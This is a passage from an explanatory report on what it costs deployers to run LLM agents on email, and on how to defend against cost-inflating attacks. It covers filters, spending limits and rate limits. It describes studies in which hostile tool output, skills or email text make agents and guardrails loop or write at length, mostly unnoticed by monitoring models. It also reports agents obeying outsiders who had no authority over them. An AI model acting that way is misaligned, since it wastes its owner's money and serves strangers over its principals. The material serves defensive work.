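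The check needs to be in the program that starts the runs, because the model can't prevent its own next run. In another test by Shapira and colleagues, Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but still answered whenever someone new addressed it. It had no way to block incoming messages. Even if Ash had stayed silent, its owner would have paid for the model call in which it decided to do so.

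Nylas also recommends limiting replies within a thread. In its sample code, if the agent has sent three replies in the last five minutes, the program passes the thread to a person instead of sending a fourth. This would quickly stop two agents that answered each other within seconds. But it would never stop the loop between the accounting company and its customer, because the support agent replies only once every two minutes. A limit of ten replies on the whole thread would stop that loop after the support agent had processed about 50,000 input tokens, which would cost ten cents at $2 per million.

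Nylas's sample code checks the thread limit after the agent has written its reply, so the deployer pays for a run even when the program blocks the email. This adds little to the cost of a loop between two agents, because the other agent stops writing when it receives no reply. But a script can keep writing to the same thread without waiting for an answer, so the program needs to check the limit before it calls the model. A thread limit doesn't protect against fake tickets and subscription emails, because each one opens a new thread.

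## Single messages that cause long, costly runs

A limit on the number of messages counts every message equally, however much work it causes. The accounting company's agent may need only one model call to answer a question about a forgotten password. If another customer attaches a year of bank statements and asks which invoices are still unpaid, the agent has to read the statements, look up invoices one after another and write a long reply. Each customer sent one email, but the runs may differ in cost by a factor of a hundred or more. In the spending identity, this difference appears in c_s, the average cost of the runs a sender starts.

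The cost of a long run also depends on how the deployer is billed. Copilot Studio charges for each action, so an email that leads to forty actions costs $2, ten times as much as the order-processing run. With per-token billing, the deployer pays for everything the model reads and writes, including text it rereads.

### Paying for the same text again

The earlier formula for input tokens follows from what an agent program sends with each call. A language model keeps no record of previous calls, so the program has to include the history every time. Some providers store the history for the program but, as Zhang and colleagues point out, can still charge for it at every call.

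As before, the opening text (the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the email) has P tokens and each tool result adds T. The model reads P tokens at the first call, P + T at the second, P + 2T at the third, and P + (N − 1) × T at call N. The multiples of T add up to 0 + 1 + 2 + … + (N − 1), which equals N(N − 1)/2, so the total input for the run is

N × P + T × N(N − 1)/2

With P = 2,000 and T = 1,500, five calls use 25,000 tokens and twenty calls use 325,000. At $2 per million tokens, five calls cost 5 cents and twenty cost 65 cents, which is thirteen times as much for four times as many calls. By the twentieth call, the history contains only 30,500 different tokens, but the model has processed each of them almost eleven times on average.

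Text costs the most when it enters a run early. If the program puts a 20,000-token attachment (about thirty pages) in the opening text, it adds 400,000 tokens to a twenty-call run because every call includes it. That is more than the rest of the run combined. If the program instead stores the attachment separately and gives the agent a tool to search it, only the passages the agent retrieves enter the history.

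The deployer pays for long output when the model writes it and again at each later call, because the output becomes part of the history sent as input. Output costs four times as much as input for the two models whose cached prices Zhang and colleagues list. At that ratio, if the model writes 1,000 tokens at the first of twenty calls, the deployer pays the equivalent of 4,000 input tokens immediately and 19,000 more over the rest of the run.

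Many providers discount repeated text because they can keep, or cache, some of the work from the previous call. Cached text costs a tenth of the normal input price with Mistral Small 4, and half with GPT-OSS-120B on the provider Groq. The table shows the best case, in which the discount covers every repeated token. Its last two columns show the bill as an equivalent number of full-price tokens.

| Model calls | Different text read | Total input | Bill if repeats cost half | Bill if repeats cost a tenth |
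|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8,000 | 25,000 | 16,500 | 9,700 |
| 10 | 15,500 | 87,500 | 51,500 | 22,700 |
| 20 | 30,500 | 325,000 | 177,750 | 59,950 |

Even with the larger discount, twenty calls cost about six times as much as five. The best case is also hard to achieve. In twenty test sessions on each provider, Zhang and colleagues found that 58% of the input on Mistral qualified for the discount, which halved the cost. On Groq only 2% qualified, and the saving was less than 1%. A deployer that budgets on the assumption that caching will work could therefore spend several times what it planned.

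### Runs stretched by a hostile tool

Researchers usually report how much an attack can lengthen a run as an amplification, the ratio of the work the attack causes to some baseline. These ratios vary enormously, partly because studies use different baselines.

Zhang and colleagues used a test system called DoW-Bench to measure the effect of the padded tool results described earlier. An agent received a short, ordinary request and called the attacker's tool, and each result encouraged it to call the tool again. The team tried six variations, some of which changed the form of the padding, spread the calls over several tools, or started small and grew. One got the model to produce long output instead. They ran 243 sessions, some of them ordinary ones for comparison, on models from six families, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large.

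In the most extreme session, the total input was 14,293 times the input of the first call. That ratio looks more alarming than it is, because any session with several calls has a ratio well above one. The median ratio for ordinary sessions was between 24 and 55 in five of the six families. Compared with ordinary sessions, the plainest attack raised the median about 180-fold on Mistral Large and threefold on GPT-4o-mini. It had no effect on Llama 3.3, because the runs ended within two turns.

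A short opening text also raises the ratio. Dividing the input formula by P gives N + (T/P) × N(N − 1)/2, so the twenty-call example has a ratio of 162.5. If P were 100 tokens instead of 2,000, the ratio would be 2,870, although the run would use fewer tokens and cost less.

Zhang and colleagues could assign a list price to 69 attack sessions. These cost 82 cents on average and $3.40 at most, while the nine ordinary sessions averaged 1.4 cents. A typical successful attack in these tests therefore cost the deployer tens of times as much as normal work.

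Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, counted output tokens instead. They altered the text a tool shows to the agent so that one request took several calls and the agent wrote at length in each, while the tool still returned the right answer at the end. They tested six models in a simulator on 464 requests that each needed a single tool. The largest increase was for Mistral Large, which wrote an average of 57,255 tokens per request instead of 87, or 658 times as many. The smallest increase was about 65-fold.

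That tenfold spread comes mostly from differences in how much the models write in ordinary use, since under attack they all wrote between 57,000 and 90,000 tokens per request. The 658 is a ratio of output tokens, although *Beyond Max Tokens* describes it as an increase in cost. In a run that writes 87 tokens, input probably costs more than output, so the total bill would rise by a smaller factor.

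The deployer might not notice such an attack by checking answers, because between 76% and 96% of the requests, depending on the model, produced both a long run and a correct result. Zhou and colleagues also had models review the agent's behaviour for signs of trouble, but these reviewers flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks, whose extra steps looked like part of the job.

The third measurement comes from a complete agent, OpenClaw. In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) installed a malicious skill in it. A skill is a package of instructions, often with some code, that teaches an agent a new task. This one made the agent go through several rounds of pointless checks before it delivered the result. Total input was 2.7 to 16.4 times that of an ordinary request, depending on the model and settings. DeepSeek V4 Flash soon wrote a script to do the repetitive part, which kept its output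 short, but its input still nearly tripled because every round went into the history. At the most demanding setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost about $1.01, compared with $0.19 normally, and failed to return the result. These prices ignore cache discounts, so they are upper bounds.

Dong and colleagues found lower ratios partly because OpenClaw reads so much input in ordinary use. It includes the instructions for every enabled skill in every call, and the ordinary request took more than 50,000 input tokens on two of the three models. Even a stranger's email that contains no attack could therefore cost a fully equipped agent's owner 19 cents.

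| Study | What the ratio counts | Baseline | Highest ratio | Most expensive run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Input tokens | First call of the same session | 14,293 | $3.40 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Output tokens | Same model with an unaltered tool | 658 | No price given |
| Dong and colleagues | Input tokens | Ordinary request to the same model | 16.4 | $1.01 |

The highest ratios from DoW-Bench and *Clawdrain* differ by a factor of nearly 900, but their most expensive runs differ by a factor of about three. Zhang and colleagues also cite *Overthinking Loops in Agents* (2026), in which Lee, Jang and colleagues report that an agent can use up to 142 times the normal number of tokens when tools lead it into repetitive loops.

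### What an email sender can do

All these attackers control a tool or skill that the deployer has already connected to the agent. They supply new text at each step, and some adjust it to what the agent has just done. An email sender writes one message and has no further part in the run unless the agent replies or opens a link, so the $3.40 session is not an estimate of what a hostile email can cost.

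The arithmetic does carry over, because the deployer pays for the history regardless of who wrote it. An email sender directly controls part of P through the message and its attachments, and influences N by asking for more work. The sender can do this without deceiving the agent. For example, a stranger could ask the accounting company to explain every charge since 2019, and a conscientious agent might spend an hour on the request.

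Shapira and colleagues found that agents often do such work for people they have no reason to obey. Their OpenClaw agents ran commands, moved files and searched mailboxes for outsiders, and refused mainly when a request looked suspicious. One agent compiled a list of 124 emails for a researcher who had no authority over it. Shapira and colleagues note that even harmless requests of this kind use the owner's tokens, but they did not measure how many.

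Some evidence suggests that hostile text alone can lengthen a run. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues tested an older attack in which the user's request contained a distracting problem and the tools worked normally. The models produced between 1.5 and 34 times their normal output, depending on the model and the set of requests, compared with at least 65 times when the tool was malicious. The reviewing models also detected the distracting problem much more often than the tool attack. An attack through the message alone therefore seems weaker and easier to detect, at least with this method. However, the text was in the user's own request, which a model is likely to give more weight than the body of a stranger's email.

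*OTora* (2026) is closer to the case of the support inbox. It covers agents that shop, handle email and operate a computer, and the hostile text can enter through the agent's instructions or through content that the agent reads after a tool call, such as a fetched email. The attack increased the number of reasoning tokens by up to ten times with almost no loss of accuracy. A run's total cost would usually rise by less, because reasoning is only part of that cost. The attack is also designed to make the agent visit an outside source that the attacker chooses. If an agent follows links in its mail, the sender can write the page it reads next and gains some of the power of a hostile tool. A deployer can prevent this by not giving the agent a tool that opens arbitrary links.

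Two other studies show that text can misdirect an agent but don't show what that costs. In *Breaking Agents*, misleading input made agents repeat actions or take irrelevant ones, with failure rates above 80% in several scenarios, but a failed run can be short and cheap. In *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026) assumed an attacker who could only send prompts, which is nearly the same position as an email sender's. They found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of 20 popular open-source agents. The flaws let an attacker fill the agent's memory or disk until it stopped working, so they threaten the deployer's service more than its token bill.

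None of these studies measures how much a hostile email would cost a working support agent's deployer. A deployer can reasonably expect that a stranger's email could multiply the cost of a run several times, and by more if the agent accepts large attachments or open-ended requests. An email alone has not been shown to raise the cost a hundredfold or more for an agent with no malicious tools and a sensible limit on attachments.

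### Limits within a run

A deployer can limit what one run spends without knowing what a hostile email can do. Before each model call, the agent program can add up the tokens and cost so far and decide whether to make the call. The model is poorly suited to this decision because it works from its current task and usually doesn't have access to the total cost.

Zhang and colleagues tested four such checks together at three levels of strictness. These were the middle settings:

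| What the program checks | Limit |
|---|---|
| Size of the input | 20,000 tokens in one call, 50,000 in the session |
| Growth since the previous call | 10,000 tokens, or three times the first call's input if the growth is over 2,000 tokens |
| Use of tools | Five steps in a row, three tool calls in one step, 15 in the session |
| Cost | $0.10 in the session |

The team applied the checks to records of 41 attacks, and all three settings stopped every one. The growth check usually acted first. At the middle setting, it interrupted only 2 of 1,050 ordinary runs. Recorded attacks cannot adapt to the checks, so the team also constructed examples that stayed just under the growth limit. The other checks stopped those at a cost of at most $0.105. In 25 live attacks, the checks ended 23 sessions before the next call, and a provider's size limit ended the other two.

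The growth check works better against a hostile tool than against a hostile email. A long email is already part of the first call, so it doesn't count as growth, and it makes later growth look small. In one constructed example with a large opening text, the growth check never triggered, and the size limit ended the session at the third call. The limit on input size therefore matters more for a support inbox, and the program should apply it to the email and its attachments before making any call.

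Output needs a limit for the whole run as well as for each call. Zhou and colleagues allowed at most 16,384 tokens per call, but their agents still wrote more than 57,000 because the limit reset with each call. A limit per call is still useful when a program checks the cost between calls. The program can't stop a call halfway, so the last one may take the run over budget, and a lower limit keeps the excess small.

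When Zhou and colleagues limited total tokens and tool calls, the attack usually still succeeded and used as much of the allowance as it could. A deployer should expect the same and assume that each successful attack will cost the full limit. With a limit of $0.10 per run, a thousand hostile emails could cost up to about $100, but not $3,400.

Limits on a single run also do not prevent files from accumulating across runs. Luo and colleagues describe an agent that allowed about ten exchanges per session and stopped each download after 30 seconds, which limited each file to roughly 300 megabytes. The agent never deleted the files, so an attacker could fill the disk by starting one session after another. Similarly, the growing memory files described earlier could raise token costs even if every run stays within its limit.

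Shortening the history can also reduce costs. Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of handling earlier tool results on two providers: keeping them all, deleting them, or replacing them with short lists of facts that ordinary code extracted without another model call. On tasks where the tools returned a lot of unneeded text, keeping everything cost between 21% and 36% more than the alternatives. But on tasks that depended on earlier results, the agent finished only 2 of 12 on each provider when the results were deleted, compared with 10 on one and 11 on the other when it had the lists of facts.

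The lists worked because the program knew which facts each tool would return. This would be easy for the accounting company's invoice records, which always have a number, a date and an amount, but harder for a customer's email, where the important sentence could be anywhere. The company could shorten the records and keep the email in full if it had already limited the email's length.

### Budgets that depend on progress

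Strict limits interrupt legitimate work. Zhang and colleagues tested the middle setting for tool use on 60 legitimate tasks of 8 to 12 steps, and it stopped all of them at the sixth step. They then changed the rule so that a long series of steps triggered it only if the history was also growing suspiciously. The revised rule stopped none of the 60 tasks, but the $0.10 cost limit still stopped seven.

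They therefore tried a budget that increases as the agent gets closer to finishing. The program itself checked ten milestones in each task, so the agent couldn't get more money by claiming to be nearly done. The budget started at $0.10, rose to $0.13 after seven milestones and reached $0.16 after all ten, which left money for the final answer. On 24 tasks with Mistral Small 4, the agent completed 22 under this budget and 13 under a fixed limit of $0.10. The fixed limit cut off nine tasks early, while the increasing budget cut off none.

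The flexible budget cost more per task than the fixed one, averaging 11.3 cents against 9.9, but less per completed task, at about 12 cents against 18. The cost per completed task includes money spent on runs that stopped early, which gave the deployer nothing.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from checking progress. The flexible budget allowed up to $0.16, and a fixed limit of $0.16 might have let the agent complete just as many tasks. The milestones add protection, because a run that makes no progress still has to stop at $0.10. The team switched off the other three checks for this test and used only one model. Caching also affected the result. With the fixed limit, the agent succeeded 9 times in 12 when that limit was tested second, after the provider had cached some of the text, but only 4 times in 12 when it was tested first. With the flexible budget, the agent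 succeeded 11 times in 12 in either order.

A budget released as the agent reaches milestones works best against a hostile tool, which keeps the agent busy without helping it finish. It works less well against a stranger who asks for a large amount of real work. If someone requests a detailed explanation of a hundred invoices, the accounting company's program can verify that the agent has found seventy of them and release more money, but the milestones don't show whether anyone will read the explanation.

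## Filtering and triage before the agent runs

Even with a cost limit on each run, 20,000 junk emails can start 20,000 runs. Triage can prevent many of those runs by lowering a_s, the share of messages admitted.

Deployers usually run several filters, starting with the cheapest, because a message rejected early costs nothing at the later stages. A typical order is a rule about who may write, a list of known senders, a check for forged addresses, a spam score, a search for duplicates, a small classifier and finally the agent. The stages before the classifier cost almost nothing per message because ordinary software can handle them.

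### Who may write

The cheapest filter is to refuse requests from strangers. A company that uses Zendesk can accept requests from anyone, only from approved email domains, or only from registered users. To keep strangers out, the company has to switch off the setting that lets anybody submit tickets. Zendesk warns that if the company only hides the web form, a script can still submit tickets through the programming interface behind it.

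After the fake-ticket campaigns, Zendesk (2026) introduced email verification in March for help centre requests from people who haven't signed in. Zendesk suspends the ticket and emails a one-time link to the address on the form. The ticket becomes active when the person clicks the link or an employee releases it. One of Zendesk's automatic rules notifies the AI agent, but these rules don't act on suspended tickets, so an unverified request doesn't start a run. If an attacker enters a victim's address, the victim still gets an email, but its standard wording contains nothing the attacker wrote.

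The new check doesn't cover requests sent to a company's support email address, so it wouldn't protect the retailer's inbox. An attacker with working mailboxes could also have a script click the links. Zendesk says some spam may still get through even with its stricter option, compulsory registration.

Nylas, the mailbox software described earlier, lets a deployer write rules that filter incoming email by the sender's full address, domain or an ending such as ".com". If a rule blocks an email, Nylas refuses it during delivery, so it never reaches the mailbox and the deployer's program gets no notice of it. If a temporary fault prevents Nylas from checking a blocking rule, it refuses the email with a code that means "try again later", so genuine mail is delayed instead of lost.

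Blocking known nuisances this way is easier than admitting only known customers, because Nylas documents a test for senders who are on a list but none for senders who aren't. A deployer with up to 50 approved domains could name them all in one rule that blocks mail from all other domains. A deployer with more could use a rule to move listed customers' mail to a folder, then start runs only for messages in that folder. The deployer's own program would have to check the folder, because Nylas promises to keep a message from the program only when a rule blocks it.

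If no rules or policies are set, Nylas delivers every message to the inbox. A policy can also limit the size, number and type of attachments, and Nylas removes any that violate these limits before it stores the message. That lowers c_s for a stranger who attaches a thousand pages, even if the email itself is delivered.

### What email authentication proves

A list of approved senders is useful only if strangers can't impersonate the senders on it, but anyone can put any address in the "From" line of an email. Three connected standards deal with this problem.

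The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) lets the owner of a domain publish which servers may send its mail. The receiving server checks this list for the domain in the return address, which most people never see. DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) has the sending server add a cryptographic signature that names a domain. Neither standard requires the domain it checks to match the one in the "From" line. A third standard, DMARC, adds this requirement. An email passes if SPF or DKIM succeeds for a domain that matches the one in the "From" line. Under the looser and more common form of matching, news.example.com matches example.com because both belong to the same organisation.

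Suppose a stranger owns the domain stranger.example and sends the retailer an email with a customer.example address in the "From" line. SPF passes because the stranger's server is on the list that stranger.example publishes, and DKIM passes because the signature is valid for stranger.example. DMARC fails because neither result concerns customer.example. But if the stranger puts a stranger.example address in the "From" line, all three checks pass. Herr and Levine point out in *RFC 9989*, the current DMARC standard, that even a bad actor can publish an SPF record and obtain a pass.

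A DMARC pass therefore shows only that a domain's owner authorised the use of that domain, not that the email is honest or wanted. DMARC also doesn't verify the part of the address before the @ sign, so if two customers use the same mail provider, the retailer depends on that provider to stop one from writing as the other. The *Technology Summary* from M3AAWG, an industry group that works against email abuse, notes that DMARC also doesn't stop lookalike domains, such as b1gbank.com for bigbank.com, or a familiar name displayed beside an unfamiliar address.

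Genuine mail can fail the checks. When a customer's old address forwards mail to the retailer, the email arrives from a server that the customer's domain doesn't list. A mailing list that adds a footer can also invalidate the signature. Herr and Levine let receivers decide how to handle a failure, and a deployer might suspend such mail instead of rejecting it.

Most of the mail in the floods described earlier would pass these checks, so authentication is more useful when combined with other filters. A message from an approved customer's address can go to the agent quickly if it also passes DMARC, and a limit on one sender's messages is easier to enforce if strangers can't use that sender's name.

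### Spam scores and duplicates

A spam filter uses evidence such as an email's wording, its links and the sending server's history to estimate how likely the email is to be spam. Zendesk rejects an email if the estimated chance of spam is 99% or higher, and nobody can recover the message. If the filter flags an email with less confidence, Zendesk suspends it for an employee to review and deletes it after 14 days without review.

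Zendesk also suspends email whose headers mark it as automatic, including mail with the "Auto-Submitted" label that Moore recommended. Other causes of suspension include out-of-office replies, mail from addresses such as postmaster@, and messages sent from the company's own support address. Labelled mail from a newsletter or another company's agent would therefore not start a run, although unlabelled mail might. Emails from the customer's AI assistant in the previous example would also be suspended, because it labels them.

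Nylas lets the deployer set spam sensitivity from 0.1 to 5 and suggests starting at 1. A higher setting catches more spam but also more genuine mail. The right setting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which the deployer knows better than Nylas.

Duplicate detection is the simplest defence against a script that sends the same email repeatedly. A program can store a short fingerprint of each text and skip any email whose fingerprint it already has. Zendesk's nearest documented equivalent counts messages instead of comparing texts. If one address sends many emails in a short time, Zendesk suspends those emails and blocks the address for an hour. Zendesk doesn't publish how many emails trigger this.

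An exact fingerprint stops matching if the script changes a single word, and a language model can cheaply rewrite the whole email. Comparing texts by meaning catches some rewritten copies, but it also matches messages from honest customers with the same problem, which can be useful. If the retailer's payment page fails and 4,000 similar messages arrive, the agent could investigate one of them for $0.20, and ordinary software could send its answer to the rest. However, a customer who also asked for a refund would get no answer to that request.

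### When a classifier pays for itself

A classifier sorts messages into categories such as "junk" and "needs the agent". It may be a small statistical model or a language model that processes each message once and outputs a single word. Unlike the earlier filters, it costs a noticeable amount per message, so the deployer has to work out whether it saves money.

Let k be the cost of classifying one message, r the share of all messages that the classifier rejects, and c the cost of a run. Without triage, N messages cost N × c. With triage, the deployer pays to classify all of them and to run the agent on those that remain:

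N × k + N × (1 − r) × c

This is less than N × c whenever

k < r × c

Suppose the retailer uses a classifier that costs $0.002 per message. At $0.20 a run, it saves money if it rejects more than 1% of the mail. Assume that it lets through 5% of the junk and wrongly stops 2% of genuine messages. On the day when 20,000 junk messages arrive with the usual 400 genuine ones, the retailer pays:

- $40.80 to classify 20,400 messages
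- $200.00 for runs on the 1,000 junk messages that get through
- $78.40 for runs on 392 genuine messages

The total is $319.20 instead of $4,080. In return, the retailer ignores eight customers.

The formula counts those eight rejections as savings. On a day with no junk, the classifier costs 80 cents and blocks eight genuine messages that would have cost $1.60 in runs. The bill falls from $80.00 to $79.20, so by this test the classifier pays for itself, even though every message it blocked came from a customer.

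A better test counts the lost mail as a cost. Let w be the share of all messages that are genuine and wrongly rejected, and L what it costs the deployer to lose one of them. Triage is then worthwhile when

k + w × L < r × c

On the flood day, the classifier saves $3,760.80 and loses eight messages, so it is worth using if a lost message costs the retailer less than about $470. On the quiet day, it is worth using only if a lost message costs less than ten cents. If the retailer sets L, the cost of a lost message, at $10, the classifier is worth using only on days with at least about 420 junk messages.

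Switching on the classifier when total volume rises would be a mistake if the extra messages were honest. Classifying the 4,000 messages about the payment page would cost $8, and the classifier would stop 80 of them. The retailer would save a net $8 by ignoring 80 customers, which is again ten cents per customer.

The retailer could instead hold rejected messages for review, as Zendesk does. On the flood day, the classifier rejects 19,008 messages. At five seconds each, an employee paid $30 an hour would need more than 26 hours to check them, which would cost $792, or $99 for each genuine message recovered. Reviewing only the messages the classifier was least certain about would cost much less per genuine message, provided most of the mistakes are among them.

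### Several filters in a row

In a series of filters, each one saves the cost of everything after it. A free filter in front of the classifier always reduces the number of messages to classify, but it may not reduce the number of agent runs.

Suppose a free spam filter stops 12,000 of the 20,000 junk messages and no genuine ones. The classifier then reads 8,400 messages for $16.80. If it lets through 5% of the remaining junk, 400 junk messages reach the agent and the day costs $175.20. But if the spam filter removes only junk that the classifier would have caught anyway, the same 1,000 junk messages still reach the agent and the day costs $295.20, just $24 less than with the classifier alone. Filters that use different evidence, such as one that checks the sending server and another that reads the text, are more likely to catch different messages.

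Wrongful rejections also add up. If three filters each independently stop 2% of genuine mail, together they stop nearly 6%, or about 24 of the retailer's 400 messages.

### Why triage doesn't set a ceiling

Each junk message costs the retailer $0.002 to classify and has a 5% chance of starting a $0.20 run, for an average cost of $0.012. This is 6% of the cost without triage, but the total still grows with the number of junk messages. The table compares this classifier with one that never makes a mistake.

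| Junk messages in a day | No triage | Classifier that passes 5% of junk | Perfect classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $80.00 | $79.20 | $80.80 |
| 20,000 | $4,080.00 | $319.20 | $120.80 |
| 200,000 | $40,080.00 | $2,479.20 | $480.80 |
| 2,000,000 | $400,080.00 | $24,079.20 | $4,080.80 |

Even with a perfect classifier, two million junk messages cost the retailer as much as 20,000 would with no triage at all.

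The 5% isn't fixed either, because it depends on what the stranger writes. If a script produces plausible questions about late parcels, the classifier may treat them like genuine mail and admit 98% of them. The flood day then costs $4,039.20, about 1% less than with no triage. No classifier that reads only the text can do much about this, since the same question from a customer would deserve an answer.

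### How accurate the filters are

The 5% and 2% in the retailer's example are assumptions. Published error rates vary so much that they can't confirm or refute them.

Spam filters perform best on old, easy data. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025), five small neural networks correctly classified 97.2% to 99.1% of emails from the Enron spam dataset, named after the energy company that collapsed in 2001, when nobody was trying to evade them. More recent junk email is harder to detect. In *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025), Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray cite an experiment in which filters trained on older collections lost up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on emails written by a language model.

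Toth and colleagues tested language models as the filter. They had a model write six variations of each of 3,300 real emails, then asked Qwen-2.5-72B and Gemini-3.1-Pro to label all 23,100 as phishing (an attempt to steal information or money by deception), spam or valid. Both models were good at detecting phishing, but Qwen recognised only 25% of the spam and Gemini 29% from the subject and text. When the models also saw the sender, links and attachment names, these figures fell to 19% and 25%. The models labelled most of the missed spam as valid.

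If the retailer's classifier let through 70% of junk, roughly in line with these results, the flood day would cost about $2,919 instead of $319. That may be too pessimistic. Toth and colleagues acknowledge that spam and legitimate marketing are hard to tell apart, so some of the errors are disagreements about labels. Most of the emails in the study were also synthetic. A support inbox can use its classifier for an easier task, which is to decide whether an email is a customer request. Even a legitimate newsletter clearly isn't one.

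The opposite mistake, stopping genuine mail, can be just as common. *Enhancing Phishing Email Identification with Large Language Models* (2025) compares four language models. The lowest rate of wrongly flagged legitimate emails was 4.7%, while Gemma 2 flagged 15%. Mistral Large missed only 5 of 4,904 phishing emails, but it also flagged 1,337 of the 1,962 legitimate ones, or 68%. At these rates, the retailer would block messages from 19, 60 or 273 of its 400 customers a day. A deployer who looked only at the share of phishing caught would choose Mistral Large, even though it would be the worst of these models for a support inbox.

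A simple program can sort messages more accurately than a language model. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) includes a test of routing support tickets to the right team. A program that weighs the words in a ticket by how rare they are chose correctly for 50% of the tickets in one set and 88% in another. GPT-4.1 was correct for 26% to 33% of the first set and 36% to 41% of the second. Its slowest answers took about three seconds, while the simple program took almost no time. The simple program presumably had the advantage of learning from labelled tickets, while GPT-4.1 had only written instructions. GPT-4.1 is also no longer a leading model. Still, a company with years of sorted tickets can train such a program for very little and run it for almost nothing per message.

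More elaborate triage does better but costs more. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an agent that talks to a customer, asks questions and decides where to send the case. Over 90% of its handovers were right (precision), and it made over 90% of the handovers it should have (recall). However, holding a conversation takes several model calls, and the agent could itself be flooded with messages. These studies also measure different things, a problem that *Triage in Software Engineering* (2025) finds throughout triage research in its own field. The retailer would learn more from a few hundred of its own emails, labelled by its support staff.

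### When the screening model becomes the expensive part

So far, k has been constant, but a stranger can raise it by sending longer emails. At $2 per million input tokens, $0.002 pays for about 1,000 tokens. If the classifier reads all of a 20,000-token junk email, k rises to four cents, and classifying 20,000 such emails costs $800. The retailer can prevent this by giving the classifier only the first 1,000 tokens of each email, but the classifier may then miss a request at the end of a long one.

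The cost can rise much further if the screening model writes out its reasoning before it decides. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *From Shield to Target* using guardrails, language models that check each action an agent proposes. Hostile text in material the agent had read made the guardrails write 13 to 63 times as much as usual. The effect appeared in all eight models tested. Six earlier attacks, tried on one of the models for comparison, lengthened its output by at most 20%.

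In complete agent systems, the slowest check took more than twelve minutes, 148 times as long as normal and far above the average. In the same system, hostile text in a tool's output multiplied token use by 9.7 on average, compared with 1.6 for hostile text in the user's instructions. In a test of ten shopping tasks, average guardrail tokens per task rose from 793 to 31,203.

The team also tried to contain the damage with a 30-second time limit on the guardrail. If the guardrail ran out of time and the system allowed the action, the agent could submit an unchecked payment. If the system blocked the action instead, the agent completed three of the ten tasks, compared with five without an attack. A token limit led to the same choice between allowing unchecked actions and blocking them.

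These guardrails screened an agent's actions, not incoming mail, so the ratios don't transfer directly. If the retailer's classifier reasoned at length and most of its cost came from output, an increase of 13 to 63 times would raise the cost of screening 20,000 hostile emails from $40 to between $520 and $2,520. Screening would then account for most of the retailer's spending.

But a mail classifier is easier to protect than a guardrail. Blocking an action when a guardrail runs out of time disrupts the user's own task, whereas a retailer whose mail classifier runs out of tokens can hold that one email, and usually only its sender suffers. The retailer should still give each email its own short time limit, because a slow email may delay others in the same queue. In one of the team's tests, a single poisoned document made other agents wait about two minutes for a shared guardrail.

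The retailer can also limit the classifier to one word of output. The classifier then can't run up a bill by reasoning, although hostile text may still change the word. One guardrail in *From Shield to Target* had learned to give short verdicts and normally stopped after about 170 tokens. The researchers got long answers from it only by forcing it to continue past its normal stopping point, which an email sender can't do.

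Switching to a more capable model may not help. Zhou, Wang and colleagues argue that better models are more exposed because they follow instructions more faithfully, but their results are mixed. On the web tasks, the same hostile text made GPT-4o-mini use 39 times as many tokens, but DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, only 4.5 times as many.

### The case for staying open

Zendesk recommends restricting a channel to verified senders, which avoids most of these problems. But after the flood of October 2025, a spokeswoman told KrebsOnSecurity that some customers preferred to accept anonymous tickets "due to various business reasons". One reason, according to Zendesk's guidance, is that some companies sell to the general public.

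Other reasons emerged when Zendesk announced its verification emails. In *Verification for anonymous help center requests*, forum user Tommy12 (2026) asked for a way to turn the new check off and received dozens of replies. One company expected many customers not to bother with the link, "so we won't hear from them". An email provider said people often write to it because they can't get into their email, so they couldn't click the link. Another company's staff fill in the form on behalf of customers, who would receive a confusing request to verify something they hadn't sent. Several commenters expected extra work from checking suspended tickets by hand. A separate post, *Why will Anonymous Requester Verification be mandatory?* (2026), mentions companies that already identify the user in another system before the form appears.

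These objections are predictions, because the companies wrote them before the change took effect, and none includes a count of customers who gave up. Zendesk replied in its announcement that rate limits and detection help but that verification is more reliable. It also gave companies a setting to turn verification off from March 19, but warned that Zendesk may turn verification back on for an account under attack.

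Suppose the retailer moves its support to a web form with a verification link, junk senders never click the link, and 20 of the 400 genuine customers don't click it either. On the flood day, the retailer pays $76 for 380 runs. It spends about $243 less than with the classifier but loses 12 more customers, which is a saving of about $20 per extra customer lost. On a quiet day, it would lose the same 20 customers and save only $4. A retailer that values a customer's message at $10 would therefore want verification only during a flood.

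Some messages are worth more than the average. An employee who wants to report theft, or a customer who has found that the retailer's site exposes other people's addresses, may be unwilling to give a working email address. If they don't complete verification, their report sits among thousands of suspended tickets until Zendesk deletes it, and the retailer won't know what it missed. The retailer could publish a separate address for such reports and have a person read them instead of the agent. A flood of messages could still bury a report there, but it wouldn't start any agent runs.

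## Rate limits and budgets for each sender

A filter judges each email separately, so a stranger whose emails pass for genuine can start a run with every one. A deployer can also track how much each sender has used and refuse to start more runs once that sender reaches a limit. This bounds n_s × a_s × c_s for that sender in the spending identity. The deployer doesn't have to judge whether an email is junk, but it does have to know who sent it, which causes most of the difficulties.

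### How a token bucket works

The simplest limit is a fixed quota, such as nine runs per address per day. But if the count resets at midnight, a script can start nine runs just before midnight and nine more just after.

A token bucket avoids this. Its tokens are unrelated to the tokens a language model reads, so "permits" is a safer name. The program keeps a balance of permits for each sender and adds to it at a steady refill rate, up to a maximum called the capacity. Starting a run uses one permit. If the balance is below one, the email waits.

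Suppose the retailer sets a capacity of three permits and a refill rate of one permit every four hours. A customer who hasn't written for days then sends five emails:

| Time | Event | Balance before | Balance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | First email starts a run | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 10:00 | Second email starts a run | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| 11:00 | Third email starts a run | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 12:00 | Fourth email has to wait | 0.75 | 0.75 |
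| 13:00 | Fourth email starts a run | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 21:00 | Fifth email starts a run | 2.00 | 1.00 |

A sender can start at most 3 + t/4 runs in any period of t hours, which allows up to nine in a day but never more than three at once. The endless exchange of thanks between the accounting company's agent and its customer's agent would fall from 720 replies a day to nine on the first day and six on each later day.

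### Charging for cost instead of messages

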